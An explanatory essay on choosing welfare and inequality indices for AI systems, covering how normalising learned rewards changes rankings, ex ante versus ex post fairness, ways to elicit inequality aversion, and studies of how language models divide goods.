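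Relabelling can still change a decision. At ε = 7, an Atkinson judge prefers policy B to policy C, with equally distributed equivalents of 7.78 and 7.61. If we add 10 to every benefit under both policies, the judge prefers C, by 19.15 to 18.13. The gaps between groups stay the same, but the ratios move closer to 1. The lowest group under C had 80 per cent as much as the lowest under B (6 against 7.5), and now has 91 per cent as much (16 against 17.5). Adding just over 1 unit is enough to reverse the choice. B overtakes C when ε reaches about 6.2 on the original scale, and about 14.2 with 10 units added. A value of ε therefore has a definite meaning only once the developer has chosen what level of benefit counts as zero.

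The next table lists which changes of scale can affect a ranking. In the two columns about one person, the change applies to that person's benefit under every option.

| Rule | Move everyone's zero equally | Change everyone's unit equally | Move one person's zero | Change one person's unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum or average | Safe | Safe | Safe | Can flip |
| Maximin | Safe | Safe | Can flip | Can flip |
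| Mean × (1 − Gini) | Safe | Safe | Can flip | Can flip |
| Nash welfare (ε = 1) | Can flip | Safe | Can flip | Safe |
| Atkinson welfare, other ε above 0 | Can flip | Safe | Can flip | Can flip |
| Kolm's exponential function | Safe | Can flip | Can flip | Can flip |
| Gini, Theil and Atkinson indices | Can flip | Safe | Can flip | Can flip |

Ranking options by total benefit requires comparable units, because the ranking depends only on people's gains and losses between options. A fixed bonus for one person adds the same amount to every option's total, so it doesn't change the ranking. Maximin depends on who is worst off, so it requires comparable levels of benefit. Gini welfare is an average of benefits weighted by rank, with weights that add up to 1, so adding 10 to everyone's benefit raises every policy's score by 10.

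The Gini index is less robust than Gini welfare because it divides by the mean. It is 0.25 for the distribution (2, 6) and 0.17 for (10, 20). Adding 10 to everyone's benefit reverses the order, because the index is then 0.07 for (12, 16) and 0.10 for (20, 30).

Kolm's exponential function has the opposite weakness, in that its ranking can change with the unit of measurement. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) uses a version of it to combine users' rewards, partly because the result does not depend on where zero is set. With κ = 1, this rule ranks B above C, with scores of 7.72 and 7.48. If we measure the same benefits in tens, so that 7.5 becomes 0.75, and leave κ at 1, it ranks C above B, with scores of 1.16 and 0.90. To keep the original ranking, a developer who changes the unit must also rescale κ.

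Economists have long disagreed about whether one person's utility can be compared with another's. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) calls utilities comparable when they all share a common unit, and uses this to justify adding them up. A common unit would be enough for a sum but not for maximin, because we can know that Ann gains twice as much as Ben without knowing which of them is worse off.

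### What pairwise choices leave open

These requirements are a serious problem for rewards learned from people's choices. The usual way to learn them is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers answer i to answer j depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(i over j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, scores of 3 and 2 give a probability of 73 per cent, and so do scores of 103 and 102. When a developer fits a separate model for each person, each person's scores therefore include a separate unknown constant. This made the worst-off group hard to identify in MaxMin-RLHF, and it also affects Gini and Atkinson welfare.

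Collecting data from more people does not remove the difficulty if each person makes only one comparison. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, compares an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but Nash welfare favours the equal answer, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. According to the survey, one comparison per person cannot reveal that the equal answer is better by this measure, because an indifferent population and an evenly divided one both split 50–50. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences.

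Even if we knew that mix perfectly, we would still not know where to set the zero on each person's scale. Adding 2 to both scores of everyone who prefers the equal answer gives them 4 under that answer and 3 under the other, while the rest still have 2 and 3. Nobody's choices change, but Nash welfare now favours the answer that looked divisive, because 3 × 3 is more than 2 × 4. That answer is also now the equal one, since everyone scores 3 under it.

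The unit of the scores is also a convention. In the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 1 between two answers' scores means a 73 per cent chance of choosing the preferred answer, so the unit measures consistency. Someone who chooses the preferred answer 95 per cent of the time has a difference of 2.9, perhaps because they care more or perhaps because they read the answers more carefully. In either case, a developer who adds up the scores counts this preference nearly three times as much as one with a difference of 1. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists the aggregation and comparison of individual utilities among the presumptions behind RLHF.

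Developers could ask people how strongly they prefer an answer, but people can exaggerate. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback* gives an example in which people assign probabilities to two answers. One person truthfully gives the first answer 60 per cent, and everyone else gives it 20. A maximin-style rule takes the lowest probability for each answer, 20 and 40 per cent, and rescales them to 33 and 67. If the first person instead claims 87 per cent, the result becomes 60 and 40, which matches that person's true opinion. The paper proposes charging people for their influence so that it is in their interest to report truthfully.

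Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much free constants can matter, though for prompts rather than people. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which leaves an unknown constant in the scores for each prompt. They took answers to 378 prompts and kept the 30 per cent with the highest scores. They then selected again after subtracting the average score of 12 separate reference answers to the same prompt from each score. The subtraction does not change the ranking of answers within a prompt, but it replaced 23 to 50 per cent of the selected answers, depending on the reward model. Human ratings of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

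The raw scores evidently contained some information about which prompts had better answers, and centring them removed it. Setting every person's average score to zero could likewise hide who is badly served. But a separate model for each person may have less information to lose, because nothing in the training relates one person's scores to another's. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained models to match each prompt's average human rating. These models selected better answers than otherwise identical models trained without that target, even when the models without it were slightly more accurate within prompts. A developer who wants to compare levels between people probably needs data about levels too, such as direct ratings of how well the system serves each person.

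### The judgement behind each normalisation

Without such data, developers choose a convention. Each one builds in a judgement about people.

| Convention | Judgement it builds in |
|---|---|
| Add one constant to everyone's scores | How close people are to having nothing |
| Give a common outside option a value of 0 | Everyone is equally well off under that option |
| Give a random choice between answers a value of 0 | A coin toss is the right baseline for gains and harms |
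| Give each person's worst option a value of 0 | Everyone's worst option is equally bad |
| Make each person's scores run from 0 to 1 | Everyone has the same amount at stake |
| Use willingness to pay | A pound matters equally to everyone |

Zhong and colleagues use a common constant, which they acknowledge cancels out of every comparison but can change which policy maximises welfare. In their example, half the users value three answers at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Nash welfare is highest for the second answer, the compromise. If the compromise were worth only 0.4 to everyone, it would still win with no constant, since 0.4 × 0.4 is more than 1 × 0. Adding 1 to every score would make it lose, because 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 is less than 2 × 1. The larger the constant, the more closely Nash welfare behaves like a plain average.

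Aouad and colleagues assume an outside option that is worth 0 to everybody. This is harmless in their work because they use average utility, which ranks options the same way wherever each person's zero lies. It would matter a great deal under maximin. Suppose the outside option is an assistant refusing to answer a medical question. A user with a doctor gains 2 units from an answer, and a user without one gains 8. If refusal is worth 0 to both, the user without a doctor looks better off, so maximin would give priority to the user who has one.

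Wojtowicz and colleagues fit a separate Bradley–Terry model for each person and set zero at the value of a random choice between two answers. One of their safeguards requires that nobody fall below zero. This floor does not depend on the unit used for each person, because rescaling cannot turn a loss into a gain. But it counts people as harmed only if they do worse than the random choice, so someone who would have done much better under the previous system could lose a lot without counting as harmed.

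Nash's bargaining solution subtracts each person's minimum before multiplying, which makes each scale's zero point irrelevant but can make the choice depend on rejected options. Suppose three options give two people benefits of (4, 6), (7, 4) and (3, 3). If each person's minimum is their lowest benefit among these options, the products are 1 × 3 = 3, 4 × 1 = 4 and 0, so (7, 4) wins. If the third option instead gave (0, 3), the products would be 4 × 3 = 12, 7 × 1 = 7 and 0, so (4, 6) would win, and the first person would get 4 instead of 7 because an option nobody would choose got worse for them.

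Rescaling everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1 avoids giving extra weight to people who answer consistently. But it also counts one person's preference about font size as much as another's preference about medical advice, if each is the largest difference that person faces. Measuring willingness to pay preserves such differences, but richer people can usually offer more. Kasy and Abebe therefore attach a welfare weight to each person's amount, and choosing those weights requires the judgement about distribution that a common unit might seem to avoid.

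### Zero and negative benefits

Learned rewards are often negative, and several rules fail on negative values. The Theil index uses the logarithm of each benefit, which is undefined for negative numbers. Nash welfare multiplies people's scores, so it can favour an option that is worse for one person and no better for the other. For example, the product is 16 for (−2, −8) but 24 for (−3, −8).

The Gini index is undefined when the mean is zero, and it can exceed 1 when some benefits are negative. For benefits of (−2, 4), the mean is 1 and the index is 1.5. Gini welfare still makes sense if we calculate it directly from the ranks, which here gives ¾ × (−2) + ¼ × 4 = −0.5. Rampisela found similar problems in fairness measures for recommender systems, some of which divide by zero in certain cases.

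Zhong and colleagues limit how low a score can go, then add a constant large enough to make every score positive. The formula then works, but someone still has to justify the size of the constant. Replacing negative scores with zero is worse, because it treats a small loss and a disaster as equal.

Another option is to use e^r instead of the reward r. These values are always positive and are the "strengths" in the original form of the Bradley–Terry model. But Nash welfare over strengths is their geometric mean, which equals e raised to the average reward. A developer who maximises it is therefore maximising the average reward, with no extra priority for people with low rewards. With the same data and model, this objective has ε = 1 on the strength scale and ε = 0 on the reward scale. If the benefits have a natural zero, such as hours saved or correct answers, it is safer to keep it. If they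 do not, Gini welfare avoids the need to choose a common zero, though it still needs levels and units that are comparable between people.

### Chances or results

Many AI systems act at random or under uncertainty, so their developers face the same choice as in Anandi's case. They can apply the welfare function to people's expected benefits (*ex ante* evaluation), or apply it to each possible outcome and average the values (*ex post* evaluation).

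Suppose Ann and Ben both want a good that only one of them can have, and having it is worth 1. We could give it to Ann or toss a coin. For comparison, imagine a gamble with equal chances that both get the good or neither does. Gini welfare for two people is three-quarters of the lower benefit plus a quarter of the higher.

| Option | Expected benefits | Ex ante welfare | Ex post welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
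| Give it to Ann | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Toss a coin for it | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both or neither | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ex ante, the coin toss is better than giving the good to Ann and as good as the gamble for both, but this calculation leaves out the inequality that the toss is certain to produce. Ex post, the toss is no better than giving the good to Ann, because one person ends up with everything either way. That calculation leaves out the chance Ben had of getting the good.

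The economist Peter Diamond used a case like this in 1967 to criticise Harsanyi's theorem for assuming that society's preferences follow expected utility. On that assumption, if giving the good to Ann or to Ben would be equally good, tossing a coin to decide must be just as good. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gave Ben a fair chance, and concluded that the assumption is reasonable for one person's choices but not for society's.

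One reply, which John Broome developed, is that the description of the results is incomplete. If Ben loses without ever having had a chance, he has been treated unfairly, and that unfairness is part of what happened. Society can then prefer the toss and still follow expected utility. This reply defends the theorem well, but it means that judging a decision requires knowing how each person came to lose, as well as what benefits each received.

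Another problem appears if Ann wins the toss. The choice is again between giving her the good and tossing a coin, so a judge who looks only at expected benefits from now on will want to toss again, and will never hand over the good. The economist Mark Machina answered that Ben has already had a fair chance and that the judge should take this into account. That seems right, but it requires a system to keep a record of the chances people have had.

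AI researchers often evaluate ex ante. Zhong and colleagues apply their welfare functions to each party's expected value. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, do the same with a generalised form of Gini welfare. They argue that maximising expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness because the welfare function is not linear. But non-linearity only explains why maximising expected welfare can lead to a different choice from maximising the welfare of expected values. It does not show that fair expectations matter more than fair results.

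How often people encounter the system matters more. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a "random dictatorship", in which the system follows the preferences of a person drawn at random. A developer can draw one person for the whole deployment or draw again for every query. They treat the two versions as equivalent because each person's expected welfare is the same under both. Suppose two users disagree about all of 100 queries, and each gets 1 unit of welfare whenever the system follows their preference. Each user can expect 50 units under either version, but a single draw gives one user 100 and the other nothing, so ex post Gini welfare is 25. With a new draw for every query, both usually end up close to 50, and ex post Gini welfare averages 48.

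Repeated use therefore brings chances and results closer together, as long as the draws are independent. For a decision that someone faces only once, such as who gets a kidney, they remain different, and the developer has to say whether the welfare function is meant to evaluate chances or results. When decisions repeat, the system may not need chance at all. Siddique and colleagues' method takes into account the rewards each party has already accumulated. A system with that information could alternate between the two users, giving each exactly 50 units.

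## Choosing an index and a degree of inequality aversion

Once a developer has decided what counts as the benefit, whose benefits to count and where the scale starts, they can begin choosing a rule by writing one plain sentence that is specific enough to exclude some rules, unlike "The assistant should be fair". For example, "We would accept a smaller total to help the groups that get least, but only up to a limit" excludes the plain average, which always ranks a smaller total lower, and maximin, which allows any loss in the total to help the group that gets least. It also excludes minimising an inequality index, because an index can fall without anyone getting help.

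The next step is to try the remaining rules on cases small enough to judge without a formula.

| Question | Rules that fit "yes" | Rules that fit "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Is (5, 5) better than (10, 12)? | Minimising an index | The welfare functions below |
| Could an unaffected third user's benefit change your choice between (4, 12) and (6, 8)? | Gini welfare | Atkinson, Kolm |
| Should your choice stay the same if every benefit were ten times as large? | Atkinson, Gini welfare | Kolm |
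| Should it stay the same if everyone had 10 units more under both options? | Kolm, Gini welfare | Atkinson |
| Can a policy have any value if one user gets nothing? | Atkinson with ε below 1, Kolm, Gini welfare | Atkinson with ε of 1 or more |

The answers can conflict. Someone who answers no to the second question and yes to the third and fourth rules out Gini welfare, Atkinson and Kolm. Of the other rules compared so far, only the plain average and leximin fit all three answers, so someone who wants neither rule has to change an answer.

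The inequality aversion parameter, ε, is worth setting only after that. The leaky bucket thought experiment is one way to turn ε into a question people can answer, and LinkedIn used another.

### LinkedIn's question about sessions

LinkedIn tests product changes by giving them to some members and not others, then comparing averages. Averages don't show how a change's effects are distributed. If ten users each visit a site once a day, a new feature could double total visits by doubling everyone's, or by more than quadrupling some people's and reducing the rest. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Experimentation*, describe a system LinkedIn built to tell these cases apart by comparing the Atkinson index in the two groups. They chose that index partly because decision-makers can set their own aversion to inequality, and partly because computers can calculate it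 from simple sums over millions of members.

To find ε, they ask a person to imagine being the chief executive of a company that expects 1 million sessions a week next year, 95 per cent of them from the more active half of its users. Engineers can change the split between the halves from 95/5 to 70/30, but the total number of sessions will fall. The person is then asked for the lowest total he or she would accept.

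The answer makes the two situations equally good, so ε is the value that solves

T₁ × (1 − A₁) = T₂ × (1 − A₂)

where T is the total number of sessions and A is the Atkinson index of the split. Solving it for several possible answers gives this:

| Lowest total accepted | Sessions left for the less active half | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 270,000 | 0.22 |
| 750,000 | 225,000 | 0.5 |
| 476,000 | 143,000 | 1 |
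| 226,000 | 68,000 | 2 |
| 167,000 | 50,000 | ∞ (maximin) |

The less active half starts with 50,000 sessions, so an answer below 167,000 would leave both halves with fewer sessions than before. No value of ε is therefore consistent with such an answer.

Almost any other answer produces a value of ε, even if the Atkinson function does not describe the person who gave it, so a second question is a useful check. Someone who accepts 750,000 should be willing to give up only about 4 per cent of sessions to move from a 70/30 split to an equal one. If that person would give up 20 per cent, which implies an ε above 2, they need to reconsider one of their answers or use a different rule.

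### What LinkedIn did with the number

Saint-Jacques and colleagues treat a rise of 0.01 in the index as equivalent to losing 1 per cent of the metric, so a person with the chosen ε would rather lose 1 per cent of sessions than release the feature. But their formula gives an equivalent loss of 0.01/(1 − A), where A is the starting index, and this is close to 1 per cent only when there is almost no inequality to begin with. The loss is 1.4 per cent at a 95/5 split with ε = 0.5, and 2 per cent if the index starts at 0.5.

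A bigger difficulty is that this reading assumes a fixed total, but features often change the total. Suppose the members of three equally sized groups have 1, 15 and 20 sessions each, and a feature raises the middle group to 19. With ε = 0.5, the index for the whole site rises from 0.191 to 0.195, so the feature counts as increasing inequality. But the total rises by 11 per cent and nobody loses sessions, so welfare rises under the same judge's formula.

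The same example shows why LinkedIn also estimates the effect on the whole site. If the company had tested the feature only on the two more active groups, the index among the people tested would have fallen from 0.005 to almost zero.

Every month, LinkedIn analyses all its experiments and picks those with the largest effects on inequality in either direction. It does not veto these experiments automatically. Instead, a core team asks their owners what they were trying to do, then meets them to discuss whether they intended the effect and what to do next. Owners of experiments that reduced inequality often invest more in the same direction. When inequality has risen, the team usually recommends looking for the groups whose outcomes are diverging, such as members in different countries or members with strong and weak professional networks.

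More than a year of these meetings showed that the effects were often unintended. Faster pages and a version of the app for slow connections helped the least active members most. One promotion had no average effect on the rest of the site but increased inequality in engagement, and the company eventually cancelled it. Notifying job seekers within minutes of a new posting reduced inequality. The researchers multiplied the published effect sizes by a random number for confidentiality, so only the directions are informative.

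This is good evidence that a large company can run such a system, but it does not show that LinkedIn found the right ε. Saint-Jacques and colleagues do not report the value the company used, how many people answered the question or whether they were managers. They also do not compare the experiments flagged at different values of ε. The choice of metric needs defending too, because LinkedIn wants sessions but members only sometimes benefit from them. Grouping notifications for the most active members reduced inequality in engagement, but we cannot tell from that alone whether anyone was better off.

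### Asking the public

In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked 300 members of the British public about inequality, with quotas for age, sex and party, and analysed data from 297 of them. Participants read descriptions of five lives, which they typically rated at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 on a scale of life satisfaction from 0 to 10.

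The method is the *standard gamble*. In the personal version, a participant chooses between a middling life for certain and a gamble that may lead to a better life or a worse one. The chance of the worse life starts at 1 in 2 and falls to 1 in 5, 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on, if necessary to 1 in a million, until the participant accepts the gamble. In the societal version, the participant acts as a policymaker and chooses between the same outcome for everybody and a policy that benefits some people and harms others. The policy will also affect the participant, who does not know whether they will benefit or be harmed, so they choose behind a simple veil of ignorance.

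If a person is indifferent when the chance of the worse outcome is p, they weigh a loss λ = (1 − p)/p times as much as an equal gain. Someone who refuses at 1 in 5 and accepts at 1 in 10 gets an estimated p of 0.14 and a λ of 6.1. The median λ was also 6.1 for each societal choice that did not involve death, compared with 2.2 for the personal ones. Across all the choices without death, 87 per cent of participants were averse to inequality in society and 79 per cent to risk for themselves. Neither attitude was related to their politics. But the middle half of participants had an average societal λ anywhere from 1.8 to 13.7, so the median doesn't show how widely they disagreed. The same was true of the median in the French survey on the Gini index.

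Most participants (73 per cent) were more averse to inequality than to personal risk. Heidari and colleagues interpret their exponent as risk aversion behind the veil, but on these figures, estimating ε from how people gamble with their own lives or money would usually give too low a value.

The estimates do not translate into a single ε either. If we take the ratings at face value, a λ of 6.1 implies an ε of about 3, 5 and 7 for the choices centred on lives rated 4, 6 and 8 respectively. Kolm's exponential function fits all three, with κ at about 0.9, because it predicts a constant λ over equal steps. This is only weak evidence that the public agrees with Kolm, because the odds were spaced so widely that λ could take only a few values, and the medians may be equal even if the true values differ.

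Cooper and colleagues also calculated an equally distributed equivalent for the United Kingdom, where mean life satisfaction was 7.45. Based on the societal choices, it was 6.53 or 5.69, depending on how they combined the participants' answers. The larger loss, 1.76 points, would be a remarkable amount of life satisfaction to give up for equality. However, people tend to overweight small probabilities, and after a typical correction for this, no loss exceeds 0.74 points. The correction relies on extrapolation, because nobody had measured the effect for chances below 1 per cent.

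### Official weights

A developer might prefer to borrow a value of ε that a government has already defended. Some governments let analysts give extra weight to gains and losses for people on low incomes in cost-benefit analysis. The weight depends on the *elasticity of marginal utility*, which works like ε and measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With an elasticity of 1, a pound for someone on half the median income counts twice as much as a pound for someone on the median. With an elasticity of 1.5, it counts 2.8 times as much.

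In November 2023, the United States revised Circular A-4, the federal guide to regulatory analysis, to add distributional weights as an option (*Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, 2025). A former Food and Drug Administration analyst who worked in 2024 on the first weighted analysis to appear in the *Federal Register* wrote Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025). The government rescinded the revision in January 2025 (Cordes, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026).

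The United Kingdom has moved the other way. In February 2026, the Treasury published a new edition of the Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending (Dunton, 2026, *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance*). According to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, the new edition more strongly encourages officials to use distributional weights where relevant. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes an elasticity of 1.0 and cites estimates of up to 1.5. The assumed value is for comparing costs and benefits at different dates, so it does not settle how to weight benefits to rich and poor people today.

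Official weights also estimate only how much an extra pound benefits the person who receives it, which ρ represents in the earlier formula. They leave out any further priority for people whose lives are going badly, which a developer may want to include. The weights suit an AI system that distributes money, but a developer would need a separate justification for applying them to hours saved or wellbeing scores.

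Their main advantage is that analysts can all use the same ones. Equitable Growth calls the incomes at which its weights stop rising or falling "an arbitrary choice", but argues that agreeing on thresholds matters more than which thresholds are chosen, because agreement makes analyses comparable.

### Aversion that depends on the stakes

All these methods look for one fixed degree of inequality aversion, but hospitals change their priorities in a crisis, from normally treating the sickest patients first to treating those most likely to survive. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, ask what kind of welfare function could justify this change.

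The obvious approach, switching at a threshold between the average in a crisis and maximin at other times, can contradict itself. Suppose two patients have survival chances of 20 and 60 per cent, and the only ventilator would multiply either chance by 1.5. Giving it to the stronger patient produces chances of 20 and 90 per cent, which average 55. Giving it to the weaker one produces 30 and 60 per cent, with a minimum of 30. Suppose also that a crisis is defined as welfare below 40. If the hospital assumes a crisis, it uses the average and treats the stronger patient, so welfare is 55 and there is no crisis. If it assumes normal times, it uses maximin and treats the weaker patient, so welfare is 30 and there is a crisis.

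Their solution is to let the weight on the worst-off person rise smoothly with welfare, and to require that the welfare level which sets the weight is also the one that results from it. In the simplest version, welfare v satisfies

v = (1 − v) × mean + v × minimum

which gives v = mean/(1 + mean − minimum). Consider a choice between survival chances of (10%, 25%) and (15%, 15%). The first scores 0.163 and the second 0.150, so the unequal option wins. If every chance is four times as high, the options are (40%, 100%) and (60%, 60%), which score 0.54 and 0.60, and the equal option wins. An Atkinson judge would make the same choice both times.

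An emergency can also call for more concern about the worst-off. Echenique and colleagues also derive the opposite family, in which priority for the worst-off grows as welfare falls, and point to governments that responded to crises by moving education money towards vulnerable students. Because the mathematics allows either direction, a developer whose system will operate in both normal and emergency conditions has to choose one and explain why, preferably before an emergency occurs.

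### Who should choose

LinkedIn's question puts the respondent in the role of a chief executive, the British study asked the public, and governments rely on officials. The choice of respondent may matter as much as the method. Kasy and Abebe argue that we should ask not only how an algorithm treats people but also who gets to pick its objective.

They propose making that power visible by working out what weights would justify the decisions an algorithm already makes. Suppose a place on a tutoring scheme costs 10 units. The algorithm gives a place to Ann, who gains 2 units of benefit, and refuses one to Ben, who would gain 5. These decisions make sense only if each unit of Ann's benefit is worth more than 5 and each unit of Ben's is worth less than 2. They therefore imply a weight on Ann's benefit more than 2.5 times the weight on Ben's, even if nobody discussed weights.

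Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, illustrates what can happen when no one questions the decision-maker's objective. A company's algorithm passes over two Black employees for promotion because it predicts that they will have more caring responsibilities. An economist concludes that the algorithm is unbiased, since it maximises profit as intended. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026) draws the political conclusion that people affected by algorithmic decisions need a say in those decisions.

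There are serious arguments for letting the developer choose. In a review of Kasy's book *The Means of Prediction*, Autor (2026) considers the objection that firms make countless products without a public vote on their design, and that customers who dislike a product can stop buying it. Developers also know which trade-offs their systems face. And experts can spot contradictory answers, which are a real concern because fewer than half of the French respondents passed all the basic checks in their survey.

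Against the market argument, Kasy argues that models learn patterns from everybody's data, so one person who withholds theirs changes almost nothing. This explains why individuals have little control over training data, but it does not show that chatbot users need a vote on the chatbot's ε. A more direct reply is that the people affected are often not the customers. Employers buy hiring systems and courts buy risk scores, and the applicants and defendants cannot choose a different system.

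Another objection is that the subject is too technical for the public. Autor answers that nobody needs to be an automotive engineer to vote on who has right of way at a crossing. That seems right about the values at stake, which LinkedIn was able to express as a question about sessions. His answer is less convincing for ε, since few people could say without help what a value of 2 implies.

Public bodies have weaknesses too. *Why Office of Management and Budget's OMB Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* argues that the American weights may have reflected the views of the Biden administration's budget office rather than society's. Their withdrawal soon after a change of president suggests that official values can be short-lived. Kasy's alternatives include *sortition*, in which randomly chosen citizens deliberate like a jury.

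People affected by a system could also state their aversion to inequality directly. *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, 2024) studies a planner who asks participants how much they mind being behind or ahead of others. Suppose an allocation gives two people 4 and 10 units. Each person subtracts 0.3 for every unit they are behind and 0.2 for every unit they are ahead, so they value it at 2.2 and 8.8, or 11 in total. An allocation of 6 each has no deductions, so it is worth 12. A planner who takes these preferences into account chooses the equal allocation, although it reduces the unadjusted total from 14 to 12.

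Relative to the plain total, the loss from listening provably grows at most in proportion to people's aversion to inequality and does not depend on how many people take part. One person can still lose a lot, and that possible loss grows with the number of participants. These results are theoretical, and the planner would also need a way to discourage people from exaggerating.

The people affected by the system, or a body that represents them, should probably answer the questions about trade-offs, while the developer calculates the parameter and shows them what it implies. The case for this is strongest where people cannot refuse the system, as in courts, welfare offices and schools. Where users can easily leave, the developer has a better claim to choose the parameter itself, if it publishes its choice.

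### Asking a language model instead

Experiments so far suggest that if developers asked a language model which option is fairest, instead of choosing an index and a degree of inequality aversion themselves, the answer would depend heavily on how they asked.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested how four models from 2024 divide goods, using ten problems that an earlier study had given to people. In one of their own examples, two people value three objects at (45, 20, 35) and (35, 40, 25).

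| First person gets | Second person gets | Benefits | What the allocation achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third object | First object | (35, 35) | Perfect equality |
| First object | Second object | (45, 40) | No envy: neither would prefer the other's share |
| First object | Second and third | (45, 65) | The most for the worse-off person |
| First and third | Second object | (80, 40) | The largest total |

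People chose equal allocations much more often than the models did. In one problem, 32.6 per cent of people chose an allocation whose only merit was perfect equality. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts and the other three models never did. In another problem, which included some money to share out, 55.1 per cent of people chose the allocation that was both perfectly equal and best for the worst-off person. GPT-4o chose it in 8 per cent of its responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 in none.

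The models put more weight on avoiding envy. Across all ten problems, 51.1 per cent of Claude's allocations were envy-free, compared with 43.8 per cent of people's. Helping the worst-off person mattered mainly in choosing among envy-free allocations.

Two of the models changed their behaviour when they could pick from a menu of four or five allocations instead of devising their own. GPT-4o then chose the perfectly equal one more than 60 per cent of the time in every problem tested, and Claude did so more than 70 per cent of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it. A developer who tested GPT-4o only with a menu would have greatly overestimated how often it divides things equally when it writes its own allocations.

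Those models are now old, but Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, used a different kind of question and found similar problems with newer ones, including GPT-5.6-Terra. Each participant received some items from a treasure divided among four pirates and judged whether the share was acceptable. The researchers compared models with 150 people on the same sequence of questions, collecting about 1,500 answers from each model. The main models matched the corresponding person's answer 55 to 67 per cent of the time. People disagreed with each other, so no model could have matched everyone, but the models matched the majority's answer only 60 to 82 per cent of the time. More advanced models did not do better. GPT-5.6-Terra scored 61 and 68 per cent on the two measures, while the much smaller Phi-4 scored 67 and 82.

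Most models were stricter than people. In one comparison where participants could see everyone's items, people accepted 86 per cent of the shares and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19 per cent. These shares met standards such as a quarter of the total value or the *maximin share*. The maximin share is the most value a person could guarantee themselves by dividing the items into four piles and receiving the worst one. It compares a person's share with a benchmark, not with the position of the worst-off, so it has little to do with Rawls despite its name.

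The wording of the question also affected the judgements. People judged 73 per cent of shares acceptable when asked directly, but only 31 per cent when asked whether to keep the share or swap it. For DeepSeek-R1, the same change raised the figure from 25 to 46 per cent. The study covers first-person judgements by people mainly in the United States and Canada, so it does not show how models would rank policies for others. But it suggests that the wording of a prompt can determine which standard of fairness a model applies without the developer noticing.

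Han and colleagues recommend asking the model to name the criterion behind each recommendation. This is worth doing, but the developer should also check the arithmetic, because Hosseini and Khanna found that models' explanations often did not match the objective they claimed to follow.

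## Testing whether the chosen policy depends on the index

Whatever index and value of ε a developer chooses, someone else can defend a different choice. The disagreement matters only if it changes which policy the developer deploys, and a five-step test can show whether it does. The first step rules out policies using comparisons that hold under nearly every welfare function, so ε needs to be debated only for the policies that remain.

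### Step 1: Remove the dominated policies

List each policy's benefits from the worst-off group upward and keep a running total.

| Policy | Lowest group | Lowest two | Lowest three | Lowest four | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 14 | 26 | 38 | 50 |
| B | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 | 30 | 50 |
| C | 6 | 14 | 26 | 42 | 70 |
| D | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 35 |

One policy *dominates* another if its running total is never lower and is higher at least once. C dominates A, although their totals tie at 14 and 26, and B dominates D, so A and D drop out. Neither B nor C dominates the other, because B is ahead for the lowest two groups and C is ahead from the third group on.

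Dividing the totals by five gives the heights of the generalised Lorenz curves, so comparing the totals is the same as checking whether one curve lies above another. If the groups differ in size, the totals must be sums over people instead of groups.

To see why a developer can discard A without choosing a value of ε, start from A's benefits and turn them into C's:

1. Give 20 units to one of the groups with 12. The benefits are now (2, 12, 12, 12, 32).
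2. Move 4 units from a group with 12 to the group with 2, which gives (6, 8, 12, 12, 32).
3. Move 4 units from the group with 32 to a group with 12, which gives (6, 8, 12, 16, 28), or policy C.

The first move is a gain that leaves nobody worse off, and the other two are equalising transfers. Anyone who counts every gain as good and accepts the principle of transfers must approve all three moves and therefore prefer C to A. Preferring B to D requires only the first of these conditions, because every group gains in the move from D to B.

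### What the theorems cover

Atkinson compared distributions with the same mean. He proved that if one Lorenz curve lies nowhere below another, its distribution has at least as high an average score under every increasing, concave scoring function. If the curves cross, some of these functions rank the two distributions in opposite orders.

Policies rarely have the same mean. In the 1980s, the economists Anthony Shorrocks and Nanak Kakwani removed the need for equal means by using generalised Lorenz curves. Trannoy and Weymark (2007), in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*, call the result the Kakwani–Shorrocks theorem and trace a version for populations of equal size back to 1949. They also explain that it applies beyond sums of separate scores, to any welfare function that rises with each person's benefit, treats people alike and is quasiconcave, which means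 that a blend of two equally good distributions is never worse than either. Gini welfare meets these conditions even though it depends on rank.

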